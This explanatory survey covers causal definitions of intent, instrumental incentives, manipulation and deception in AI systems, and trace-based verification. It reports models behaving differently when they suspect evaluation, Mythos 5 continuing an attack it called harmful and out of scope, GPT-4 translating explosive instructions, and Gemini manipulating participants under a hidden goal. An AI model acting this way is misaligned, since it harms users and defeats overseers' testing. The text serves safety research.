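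The reference set comes from this earlier work, and choosing a different one can change which outcomes count as intended. Suppose a bystander can save two strangers and ruin a new pair of shoes, or save one stranger and keep the shoes clean. The bystander values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and any rescue takes effort valued at 1. Saving one person is worth 9 and saving two is worth 8.5, so the bystander saves one. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the bystander intended only to save a life. If it also includes saving two people, the bystander intended to protect the shoes too. For this reason, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including the morally expected action in the reference set. Someone still has to decide which alternatives to include, just as someone has to choose the default action in definitions of harm.

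The definition has two steps. First, an agent intends to *affect* a variable if the variable belongs to a smallest set that passes the test when it is fixed in every setting. Second, the agent intends to *bring about* a particular value of that variable if the agent considers the value possible and no other possible value has higher expected utility. The second step deals with cases like a doctor who removes part of a cancer patient's lung in a risky operation. The doctor intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient to die, because survival is the better result.

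Ward and colleagues object that the best possible value may be one the agent cannot influence. Suppose a few of the shopping app's users are office managers who will order ten pairs of headphones whatever the assistant does. The assistant intends to affect purchases, and a ten-pair order pays the most. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it therefore intends the ten-pair orders, which it cannot influence, and does not intend the single sales that its recommendations cause. (Ward and colleagues' own example is a video recommender that does best when a user falls asleep with the app running.) Ward and colleagues' definition gets both cases right because it fixes outcomes separately in each setting and drops every setting in which the outcome would have happened anyway.

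Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had also noticed that, under their definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize, though most people would say the buyer only hopes to.

Ward and colleagues' version solves only some of the problems with the earlier one. Its verdict still depends on which variables the modeller includes. In a version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person intends his death.

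The test can also miss something the agent clearly wants. Suppose studying for an exam lowers a student's utility by 1. Good grades raise it by 10, and they will get her a job that raises it by another 10. If the good grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and she would have no reason to study. If only the job were guaranteed, she would still study for the grades. The smallest set therefore contains only the grades, so under the test she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the expected answer, that she does intend it, by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring. Ward and colleagues' conditions give the same result as the test on the original model, so they need a similar change.

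### Intended outcomes have the decision as a cause

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome in some setting, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. If the outcome in that setting were the same under the reference policy, fixing it there would change nothing. The setting could then be dropped without affecting condition 2, which contradicts condition 3. The outcome must therefore differ under the reference policy.

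It follows that an agent never intends what it believes it cannot influence. The theorem doesn't require the agent's beliefs to be true, so an agent can intend an outcome that its action cannot produce. An agent can intend an outcome only if the causal graph has a path of arrows from the decision through the outcome to the agent's utility, which is also the graphical condition for an instrumental control incentive.

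The proof establishes but-for causation, which is stronger than actual causation. This is a problem when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. In a case from Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Jones is certain of this, Smith dies in Jones's model whatever Jones decides, so under Ward and colleagues' definition Jones does not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that he does. But if Jones cares only about whether Smith dies, he has nothing to gain from the poisoning, so he lacks the intent under their formula too.

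### Inferring intent from behaviour

Nobody can simply look up the beliefs and utilities of a trained AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that needs neither. It uses the agent's policy oracle, written Γ. The model M now describes the environment as it really is, and Γ(M) is the policy that the agent adopts there. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing it makes the agent change its policy:

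Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed in the chosen settings at its values under π), where π = Γ(M).

As before, Y must include the outcome in question, and both Y and the chosen settings must be as small as possible.

The two definitions agree under two assumptions. The policy oracle must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it gives a policy with the highest expected utility under every intervention. The agent must also prefer its policy to a reference policy only when its own policy does strictly better. Without the second assumption, Bob might burn down the garage out of habit, even if he were sure of the insurance money and indifferent to the garage. Leaving it alone would be just as good, so he intends the payout under the first definition, but his behaviour would not show this.

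If an agent adapts badly, ascribing intent in this way can miss an intention, because the agent fails to respond when an outcome it wants is guaranteed, or find one that isn't there, because the agent changes its policy for an unrelated reason. Ward and colleagues say the method is more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent.

### CoinRun and GPT-4

In 2024, Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent had trained with coins in many places. When it got a coin at the start, it no longer headed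 for the end, which showed that it intended to get the coin. Checking every minimal set of variables was not feasible, so the first result doesn't rule out that the coin was one reason among several.

Many reinforcement learning agents learn which actions lead to reward without building a model of their environment, and it is debatable whether they have beliefs. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) compares these agents with a legal definition of intent, on which a person must want an outcome, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Such an agent can be said to want what its reward favours, but the paper acknowledges that "belief" may be too strong a word. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead applies Ward and colleagues' definition to a system's design, counting an outcome as intentional if it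 is the reason for the algorithm's structure.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They treated the prompt as a description of an environment and the reply as GPT-4's policy in that environment. They then added to the prompt a sentence that guaranteed some outcome.

In one demonstration, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that GPT-4 intended its first reply to get the user medical help.

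In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept steering toward a tropical fruit that monkeys love if the user suggested an apple. GPT-4 therefore intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". In a further version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and moved on to "banana" once that had worked.

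A third demonstration went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Because GPT-4 changed its behaviour when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, a naive application of the test implies that it had intended the user to learn how to make C-4.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, just as Louis did not recognize his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. A control prompt that named C-4 without saying that the user knew how to make it could show whether the name alone caused the refusal.

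The published examples show one reply to each prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a different reply could be due to chance. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2026) argues that running a model again on a changed prompt is a sound way to find out what it might have answered. On this view, the original reply carries no information about the reply to a different prompt, so there is nothing to infer in Pearl's first step. Researchers can then run each prompt many times and compare how often each kind of reply appears.

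### When the model suspects a test

Researchers have since used prompt changes on a larger scale to find out why models behave as they do. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an investor pitch and gave it a document revealing that the company's main client used the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model exposed the problem in 65 percent of runs. Removing the ethical content lowered this to 35 percent, and also removing several other possible motives lowered it to about 3 percent. Kimi K2.5 apparently had several reasons for exposing the problem, and some were enough without the others. Like Ward and colleagues, Aditya and Gerson had trouble establishing what each edit had actually changed.

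Such experiments also work only if the model treats the scenario as real. If it treats the heart attack as invented, telling it that an ambulance is coming shows only how it behaves in a story. The problem is worse if the edit itself makes the model more or less likely to treat the scenario as real, because that alone may change its behaviour.

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested 23 models in 11 scenarios. They varied 12 features of the scenarios, including whether a forbidden act, such as suppressing a message, would achieve its purpose. An agent that acts for the sake of an outcome should stop when its action cannot produce that outcome, but this feature had only small effects. They took this as some evidence that consequences were not strongly driving the models' misbehaviour, but cautioned that their edits were often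 subtle and that the models might not have believed them. In Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, whether the act would achieve its purpose had about as much effect on how often the models mentioned being tested as a conflict between their goals and people's did.

The evidence on whether suspicion changes behaviour is mixed. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* describes experiments on eight open-weight models across four benchmarks. Adding remarks about being tested to the models' written reasoning, or removing them, generally changed the answers little. Aditya and Gerson likewise found that Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned a test. Neither result covers suspicions a model doesn't write down.

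With Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Whether a model behaves better or worse can also depend on what it thinks the test is for. In Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, Gemini behaved more ethically than usual when it took a scenario for a safety test or a trap, and less ethically when it took it for a puzzle or a simulation. The Gemini findings are correlations, but *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) provides some causal evidence. Its experimenters inserted thoughts about being tested into a model's reasoning, and the model refused fewer requests when the thoughts were about a capabilities test than when they were about a safety test.

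Telling a model that it is not being tested may help. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a particular marker when it detects a test. Telling the model in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much smaller effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated. Other models may not believe either statement.

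A model may accept new information when asked about it but not act on it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was using in a simulated cybersecurity task, adding evidence that its target was a real person outside the exercise. With more evidence, the model more often said, when questioned, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking just as often. An unchanged policy is therefore weak evidence about intent unless researchers can show that the edit changed the beliefs the model acts on. The team left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because that model suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

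## Manipulation as an incentive to change a person's beliefs or choices

Manipulation means influencing a person's beliefs, feelings or choices in an objectionable way, but people disagree about what makes influence objectionable. Some definitions require that the manipulator benefit. A recommender that earns money from clicks benefits when its users become more predictable, even if none of its designers wanted that. A causal influence diagram can reveal an incentive to change users in this way before anyone trains the system.

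Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has one over a variable X if it would gain or lose utility if its decision could affect X separately from everything else. The formula uses a nested counterfactual, like the earlier one for posts, opinions and clicks. U(X(d)) is the agent's total utility under its actual decision, but with X as it would have been under a decision d. If o is what the agent observes, it has an incentive over X when, under every optimal policy, some decision d gives

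E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

For example, suppose a recommender shows one post, and users would click on it more if they held the opinions that a different, enraging post would produce. The two sides then differ.

The graphical test is simpler. Some choice of equations for a diagram produces an instrumental control incentive over X exactly when the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through X to a utility node. Finding a path does not show whether the actual equations produce the incentive, or how strong it is. The recommender has no such incentive over the opinions a user had before opening the app, because it cannot change them, even if it would earn more from users with different ones. It also has none over an opinion that the posts change but that has no effect on clicks, because changing that opinion is only a side effect.

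### A helpful recommender and an addictive one

Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that gets a reward of 1 whenever a user watches what it shows. Half of users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the recommender receives each user's preference as input. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Users watch anything that matches their preference and anything addictive.

The recommender can therefore get the maximum utility by giving users what they prefer or by always showing addictive content. In both cases, it has an incentive to influence whether users watch, because showing drama to a comedy fan would reduce its utility from 1 to 0. It has no incentive to influence the user's preference, because the preference comes before the decision in this diagram.

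Intent does not distinguish the two policies either. The reference policy here is to always show comedy, which earns 0.5. Both optimal policies earn their extra 0.5 from drama fans, so under both the recommender intends drama fans to watch.

An intervention on the user's response does separate them. It replaces the equation for watching with one in which users watch only what matches their preference, so addictive content no longer works.

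| Policy | Earnings with ordinary users | Earnings when addictive content has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Show what the user prefers | 1 | 1 |
| Always show addictive content | 1 | 0 |
| Always show comedy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The addictive policy depends entirely on a weakness that the intervention removes. But to write the new equation, the modeller had to decide what a user would watch if nothing tempted them.

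The modeller also decided that preferences stay fixed. In a real app, today's recommendations may change what a user likes next week. If a diagram includes next week's preference and watch time, a path runs from today's decision through the preference to utility, and the recommender may have an incentive to change the preference too.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four elements that a definition of manipulation might include, but they do not settle on one combination.

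An *incentive* exists if influencing people increases the reward a system receives in training. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, because a system may never learn to exploit it, and an untrained system could, with tiny probability, manipulate someone by chance. *Intent* distinguishes a system that reliably acts on its incentive from one that happens to manipulate someone while trying random actions.

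*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. *Harm* is the most contested ingredient, because people disagree about which changes in belief or preference are bad.

Causal models can already express incentives with the path test, intent with Ward and colleagues' definition, and harm by comparison with a default action. Covertness is harder to express. A modeller could add a variable for what the user knows, then ask whether the user would have made the same choice if told what the system was doing. But the modeller would have to decide which facts matter, since a user may not know how the system chooses its recommendations, how developers trained it, or even that a system is involved.

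*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users toward an objective hidden from them. The paper introduces an interface that discloses manipulation during a conversation. In causal terms, the interface is an intervention on covertness, and the experiment tests whether disclosure reduces the change in users' beliefs.

### Deception

Deception has a more precise causal definition than manipulation, though researchers often work without one. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* cites a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39 percent of which gave no formal definition.

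Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt proposed the causal definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), using causal diagrams with more than one agent. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as three conditions. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
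3. S does not believe the proposition.

Belief here depends only on behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It either defends or retreats. Its opponent sees this move but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gains 2 if it avoids an attack. It also gains 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

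In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only after a retreat. A weak signaller earns 2 by defending but would earn only 1 by retreating, because the opponent would attack. It would earn 3 by retreating if the opponent were certain not to attack, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. The opponent acts as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, and it would attack if it knew the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller defends whatever its type, so it does not meet the conditions for believing that it is strong. All three conditions for deception therefore hold.

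The definition does not require a false statement. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to stop a person from boarding a plane tells them about real recent crashes. This is deception if the listener stays behind because of a false belief that the flight is dangerous, and the speaker does not share that belief. But addictive content can keep people watching without giving them any false belief, so Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

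### Removing the incentive

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separate model of the user's original preferences makes the predictions, so the recommender can no longer increase its reward by changing the user's opinions. The predictions must not include the effects of earlier posts. One way to ensure this is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

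Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize this idea. They call part of the environment *delicate* if, like a person's political beliefs, it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A path-specific objective scores each action by the utility it would produce if the delicate part had the state it would have had under a default action. Training on this score cuts the path from the decision through the delicate part to utility, which removes the instrumental control incentive.

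In a simple test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. When the person's position is treated as the delicate part, the agent takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person were still in the way. If a random action knocks the person into the river, the agent then takes the short path. It has no reason to push the person, but it also doesn't try to keep them out of the river.

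Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty to the platform, as delicate, because they considered it fine to earn loyalty through good service. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. It did not stop the drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Removing the incentive is therefore enough for safety only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it.

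Path-specific objectives can also remove influence that people want. In another game from Sahbane and colleagues, an adviser sees a number that a bettor has to guess. The adviser earns utility when the bettor guesses correctly, but one time in ten it can earn more by misleading the bettor. A path-specific objective that cuts the link between the two players removes the adviser's incentive to mislead the bettor, but it also removes the incentive to help, so neither player learns anything useful.

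Sahbane and colleagues propose a *shield* instead. Training starts from a policy known to be safe, and the shield accepts a better one only if a check finds no deception in any setting. This produced the best honest policy in both the betting game and the war game. Checking every setting is feasible in games this small, but may not be in realistic ones. The shield would also accept a policy that showed users addictive content without giving them false beliefs.

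### Persuasion, teaching and accidents

A definition of manipulation should exclude honest persuasion and teaching. The table applies the causal definitions to these cases and to influence that nobody intended.

| Case | Incentive over the person | Intended influence | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maths tutor rewarded for students' progress | yes | yes | no |
| The adviser when it reports the true number | yes | yes | no |
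| The recommender that shows addictive content | yes | yes | no |
| The weak signaller that defends | yes | yes | yes |
| A recommender with a path-specific objective whose users' preferences drift anyway | no | no | no |

The tutor and the addictive recommender get the same result in every column. Some researchers propose treating all intentional influence as manipulation, which would cover both. Carroll and colleagues object that a tutoring system would be useless if it did not try to change what students believe, and that people can consent to such influence.

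Covertness and harm can separate the two cases. Students know the tutor is trying to teach them, and they are usually better off for it. A viewer may not know why the next video is so hard to resist, and might have been better off doing something else. Covertness also helps classify graphic smoking warnings, which work on people's emotions without telling them anything new. Carroll and colleagues doubt that these warnings are clearly manipulative, and the warnings' purpose is not hidden.

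The last row shows a case that a definition based on incentives or intent excludes. If the drift makes users worse off than the default would have, the recommender harms them regardless of its incentives or intent. Whether this is manipulation depends partly on how the word is defined, but a regulator concerned with the effects on users would want to count it.

### The baseline of the uninfluenced person

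Measuring how much a system has changed someone requires knowing what that person would have been like without its influence. The simplest baseline is the person at the start, but people change anyway, and many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps its readers informed.

Another baseline is how the person would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues ask whether "without" a recommender means random posts, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. Even if everyone agreed on one of these, people might become more polarized under it, and a designer who uses it as the standard is making a political judgement.

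Measuring harm and training with a path-specific objective both require this baseline description of an uninfluenced person. Harm is one of the two factors that distinguish the tutor from the addictive recommender. The definitions of an instrumental control incentive and deception don't need the baseline, because the first depends on the effects of the agent's own possible decisions and the second depends on whether a belief is false.

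Farquhar and colleagues accept that designers must choose a baseline, and offer three options. The most principled is to simulate how the person would change under a default policy that the designers trust. If they can't do that, they can use a rule for how preferences normally develop, or assume that preferences stay as they are. In the recommender simulation, all three slowed the drift by similar amounts, and the default policy did slightly better. This is limited reassurance, since the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users changed.

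Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users. A platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. This would give users a say in the baseline, but platforms have a financial interest in ignoring some of the answers. People might also approve of a change because the recommender has altered what they approve of.

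### Measuring manipulation in conversations

Researchers can also measure the effects of manipulation in experiments with people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

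Participants first recorded a view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as their support for a policy or how they would divide an investment between two funds. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In two, participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. The researchers prompted the model to use specific manipulative tactics in one of these conditions, and in the other gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. In the third condition, participants read flip cards that also favoured one side.

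Afterwards, participants recorded their view again and chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition, asking to consult an adviser, or giving up part of a bonus payment. The table gives odds ratios relative to the flip cards, with the manipulative prompt first and the goal-only prompt second. A value of 1 means the model and the cards did equally well.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
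|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or sought advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In finance, for instance, 65 percent of participants who started on the other side switched after talking to the model with the manipulative prompt, compared with 62 percent with the goal-only prompt and 35 percent with the cards. The effects on actions were weaker. Neither prompt had a clear effect on either action in health, on donations in public policy, or on seeking advice in finance.

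All these outcome measures compare groups. Because participants were randomly assigned, researchers can attribute the differences to the conditions, but they cannot tell which participants would have kept their views if they had read the cards. The measures also count people who changed their minds because of good arguments, so Akbulut and colleagues call the result "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

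The odds ratios depend heavily on the baseline. With the manipulative prompt, the model strengthened the views of 59 percent of eligible participants in health and 49 percent in finance. Yet the odds ratio is close to 1 in health and almost 5 in finance, because the cards alone strengthened 58 percent of views in health and only 17 percent in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been more convincing because they looked like reviews from a focus group. The study compared two kinds of one-sided influence and had no group that received neither.

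A separate measure classifies the conversation itself, using another language model to check every response in the public policy studies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of responses under the manipulative prompt and 8.8 percent under the goal-only prompt. A rule that forbids these cues would be a trace property, because a checker can apply it to one conversation at a time.

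The classifier was 95 percent accurate on clear examples, but only 57 percent accurate on a harder set made up largely of responses that an earlier version had flagged. On a small sample of such cases, experts agreed only weakly with the classifier and agreed with lay raters no better than chance.

Using more cues did not reliably make the model more persuasive. In public policy, the two prompts produced a large difference in cues but no significant difference in any outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in participants' views, while blaming an out-group was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt mainly when participants resisted.

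Neither kind of measure tests whether the model has an incentive or intention of its own, because the researchers gave it the hidden goal in both prompts. To test for intent, they could tell the model that the participant already agrees and see whether it stops arguing, much as Ward and colleagues had the user suggest a banana.

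## The argument that a set of traces cannot settle these questions

The causal definitions of harm, intent and incentive all depend on what would have happened if something had been different. The argument below is that hyperproperties are not general enough to express these definitions, even though a hyperproperty can compare every run that a system can produce.

1. Whether a system satisfies a hyperproperty depends only on its set of traces.
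2. Two systems can have the same set of traces even though an event made a difference in one and no difference in the other.
3. Therefore, no hyperproperty holds for exactly those systems in which the event made a difference.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because a hyperproperty that matched the causal verdict would have to both contain and exclude the shared trace set. Premise 1 is true by definition, since T ⊨ H means T ∈ H, so the argument depends on premise 2.

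### One trace, two kinds of user

Suppose the shopping assistant has a single user and always recommends the headphones, so R = 1. A persuadable user follows the recommendation, so B = R. A determined user buys regardless, so B = 1. With either user, the system has only one trace, in which the assistant recommends the headphones and the user buys them. But setting R to 0 gives B = 0 for the persuadable user and B = 1 for the determined one. The recommendation made a difference only to the persuadable user, which proves premise 2.

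The two systems also differ in harm, intent and incentive under the earlier definitions. Suppose the user regrets the purchase, which lowers their utility by 1, and the default action is to recommend nothing. The harm is 1 for the persuadable user and 0 for the determined one. If the assistant earns a commission and knows which kind of user it has, it intends the persuadable user's purchase and has an incentive to influence it. It has neither the intent nor the incentive with the determined user, because the sale would happen anyway.

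Barbero and Sandu (2017) discuss the same problem in logic in *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence*. They work with sets of assignments, called teams. Each assignment gives every variable a value, like a row in a table. A statement such as "Y depends on X" is about the whole table, much as a hyperproperty is about a whole trace set. They argue that a table is still not enough for counterfactuals, because a dependence that holds in every row may be a coincidence that an intervention would remove. In the purchase example, the table has one row, so every variable trivially depends on every other.

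*Characterizing counterfactuals and dependencies over causal and generalized causal teams* (2022) gives an example in which a variable Z depends on U, X and Y, and setting X to 1 produces a row with U = 1, X = 1 and Y = 2. No row of the original table has this combination, so the value of Z cannot be filled in without the function for Z. Selecting the rows that fit the evidence, as in the first of Pearl's three steps, requires only the table, but changing a variable also requires the functions. The paper therefore defines a causal team as a set of assignments together with a system of functions.

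### When the recommendation is an input

The two systems have the same trace set because the assistant always makes the same choice. If a modeller instead treated the recommendation as a free input, chosen by something outside the system, each system would have to respond to either choice, and the trace sets would differ.

| User | Traces if the assistant always recommends | Traces if the recommendation is an input |
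|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | (recommend, buy) | (recommend, buy), (don't recommend, don't buy) |
| Determined | (recommend, buy) | (recommend, buy), (don't recommend, buy) |

A hyperproperty can now give the causal verdict by requiring the system to have both the trace with a recommendation and a purchase and a trace with neither.

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, proved that noninterference is equivalent to the absence of a causal effect. They wanted to find out how websites use information about their visitors. In one experiment they discuss, Latanya Sweeney found that searches for characteristically Black names brought up more ads with the word "arrested" than searches for characteristically white names.

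Tschantz and colleagues divide a system's inputs and outputs into high ones, such as sensitive information about a visitor, and low ones, such as the ads on a page. A system satisfies probabilistic noninterference if any two input sequences with the same low inputs produce the same distribution of low outputs. On the causal side, X has an effect on Y given Z = z if there are two values x₁ and x₂ for which

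P(Y | do(X = x₁, Z = z)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x₂, Z = z)).

Their theorem states that a system violates noninterference exactly when the high inputs affect the low outputs for some fixed sequence of low inputs. To connect the two definitions, they turn the system into a causal model with a variable for each input and output at each moment, and they take the equations for the outputs from the system's rules. Setting an input variable by intervention is then the same as giving the system that input, so both definitions compare the same runs.

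The theorem is about whether some change to the inputs would change the outputs. Harm and intent also depend on what would have happened in a particular case. If a system is deterministic and its traces record every input, an auditor can also work this out by finding the trace that differs from the actual one only in the recommendation. But the outcome may depend on noise that the traces don't record, such as the kind of user.

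Suppose the app has many users, the recommendation is an input, and the traces record only recommendations and purchases. The table compares the population from the first section with another that includes contrary users, who buy only if nobody recommends the headphones.

| | Original population | Population with contrary users |
|---|---|---|
| Determined | 20% | 10% |
| Persuadable | 30% | 40% |
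| Uninterested | 50% | 40% |
| Contrary | 0% | 10% |
| Buy after a recommendation | 50% | 50% |
| Buy without one | 20% | 20% |
| Buyers after a recommendation who would not have bought without it | 60% | 80% |

The two populations produce the same traces with the same probabilities, but the probability that a logged sale depended on the recommendation is 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other. Premise 2 therefore holds even with free inputs if the traces omit noise that affects the result.

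The modeller could record each user's kind in the trace, since a state can hold anything. This would distinguish the two populations, and also the two single-user systems at the start. But a label such as "persuadable" describes how someone would respond to each possible recommendation, so adding it to the traces copies part of the causal model into them.

### Changes that no input can make

Many causal questions concern changes to something other than an input. The simplest case is a choice the policy never makes, such as leaving out the recommendation when the assistant always makes one. Harm often depends on such a choice. If a hospital treats every patient, none of its traces records what happens under the default action of giving no treatment.

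Traces can also fail to show how an assistant would react if a person responded differently. Suppose every user accepts an assistant's first offer. One assistant would let a user who declined leave, and another would pester them until they gave in. Both systems produce only the trace (offer, accept). To tell them apart, we would have to set the user's answer to "no", which no user in either system ever gives.

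However, the traces are sometimes enough to work out what would happen if a person responded differently. Ward and colleagues give the example of a recommender that always shows addictive content. The modeller supplies a new equation in which users watch only what matches their preference. The traces already show what the recommender offers each kind of user, and nothing else in the model reacts to whether they watch, so the traces and the new equation together imply that the recommender would earn nothing. The pestering assistant is different because it reacts to the user's answer, and the traces do not show how.

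The third case is a change inside a program. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack on a user logging in to a server. The attacker pretends to be the server and sends the user a false encryption key. The user checks the key with three notaries, which are services that confirm whose key it is, and accepts it if at least two agree. All three are dishonest and confirm the false key. The user then sends a password, which the attacker uses to get into the account.

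Datta and colleagues look for the causes in two steps. They first use only runs of the programs as written to find a shortest part of the log that guarantees the break-in. They then replace some of the remaining actions with ones that return an arbitrary value, and check whether the break-in still happens regardless of that value. The break-in still happens if they replace one notary's answer, but not if they replace two. They therefore find three separate causes, each including a different pair of notaries.

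The second step uses runs that the original system cannot produce, because the dishonest notaries confirm every key. If we rewrite the user's program so that it still contacts all three notaries but relies only on the third, the system's traces stay the same, provided each message reaches its intended recipient. Datta and colleagues leave the user's check of the answers out of their traces because it is an internal step. In the rewritten system, the third notary's answer is part of the only cause, and the other two notaries' answers make no difference. The two systems therefore have the same set of traces but differ in what caused the break-in, as premise 2 requires.

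### Causation on a given trace

Datta and colleagues observed that actual causation is not a trace property, because finding a cause requires looking at counterfactual runs. In *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems* (2022), Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues proved a version of this for reactive systems, which keep receiving inputs and producing outputs. They define a cause as a trace property of the inputs and an effect as a trace property of the outputs. For example, the cause might be "the program requests access at the first step", and the effect might be "the program eventually gets access".

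Their Theorem 6 fixes a cause C, an effect E and a trace π. It states that there is no trace property P such that, for every system T that can produce π,

T ⊨ P if and only if C is a cause of E on π in T.

The proof uses two machines, which we can picture as lights that start off. One has no button, and its light comes on at the second step and stays on. The other has a button. If someone presses it at the first step, the light stays off forever. Otherwise, the light comes on at the second step, as in the first machine.

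Let π be the trace in which nobody presses the button and the light comes on. On the machine with a button, the light came on because nobody pressed it. On the machine without one, nothing could have kept the light off, so there is no such cause.

Now suppose a suitable trace property P existed. The machine with a button would satisfy it, so P would contain all that machine's traces, including π. But π is the only trace of the machine without a button, so that machine would also satisfy P. P would therefore classify it incorrectly.

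The same method showed that noninterference is not a trace property. But the two machines have different trace sets, so a hyperproperty can tell them apart. Theorem 6 therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the argument at the start of this section, which also rules out hyperproperties. Coenen and colleagues then check causation as a hyperproperty.

But they cannot always do this with the system's own traces. One of their examples is an arbiter, a component that gives programs access to a shared resource. A program requests access at the first and second steps and gets it at the second step, in response to the first request. The second request has no effect. Without the first request, the program would still have gained access at the third step because of the second request, so the first request fails the but-for test.

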